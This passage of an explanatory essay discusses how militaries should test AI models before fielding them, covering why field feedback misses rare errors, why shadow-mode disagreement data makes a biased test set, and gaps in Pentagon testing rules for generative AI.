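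Those who want representative evidence first can reply that field feedback rarely reveals the vehicles a model misses. Suppose a model reports no vehicle in 50,000 of a week's images, but 40 of them do contain one. An analyst who examined 1,000 of the 50,000 at random would find, on average, fewer than one missed vehicle, and would have to examine about 25,000 to find 20.

Feedback gathered within days also comes too soon to reveal rare errors. Patriot fired on a friendly aircraft about once in 20,500 sorties, and its operators learned of the fault from the deaths it caused. A software update made after such an error can only prevent later ones.

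The amount of evidence a force needs before fielding a model should therefore depend on what happens when the model is wrong. Early fielding makes sense for the drone in the border example because an analyst checks its alarms and the force can keep its other ways of searching. It is much harder to justify for a weapon that picks its own target after losing its radio link. The National Academies recommend an operational test before fielding any substantive update to a system that can produce lethal effects, though they accept that a realistic simulation could sometimes replace the test.

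A force can also collect field data before it relies on a model. It can run the model on live video without showing anyone the output, then compare its answers with those of analysts working as usual. The National Academies describe a similar practice in self-driving cars, some of which save data when the software and the driver disagree. These disagreements are useful for training but would make a misleading test set. If the model and the analysts disagree on 2% of images and the model is wrong in half of those, it scores 50% on the saved images, even though it may be right about 99% of the time overall. A fair score requires a random sample of all the images, including those on which they agree.

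Better preparation would reduce the conflict between moving quickly and gathering evidence. The National Academies report that one company's system for Project Maven cut the time needed to evaluate a model on withheld data from months to hours. Most of the delay therefore comes from collecting and labelling the images, which a force can do before it has a model to test. GAO has also urged the Pentagon to involve testers early, test repeatedly during development and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

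The greatest gap is in the rules for general-purpose models. The Department of Defense manual requires a withheld, representative test set, but it does not apply to generative AI, so the requirement does not cover these models. The January memo also calls for the latest models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves only enough time to run an existing test.
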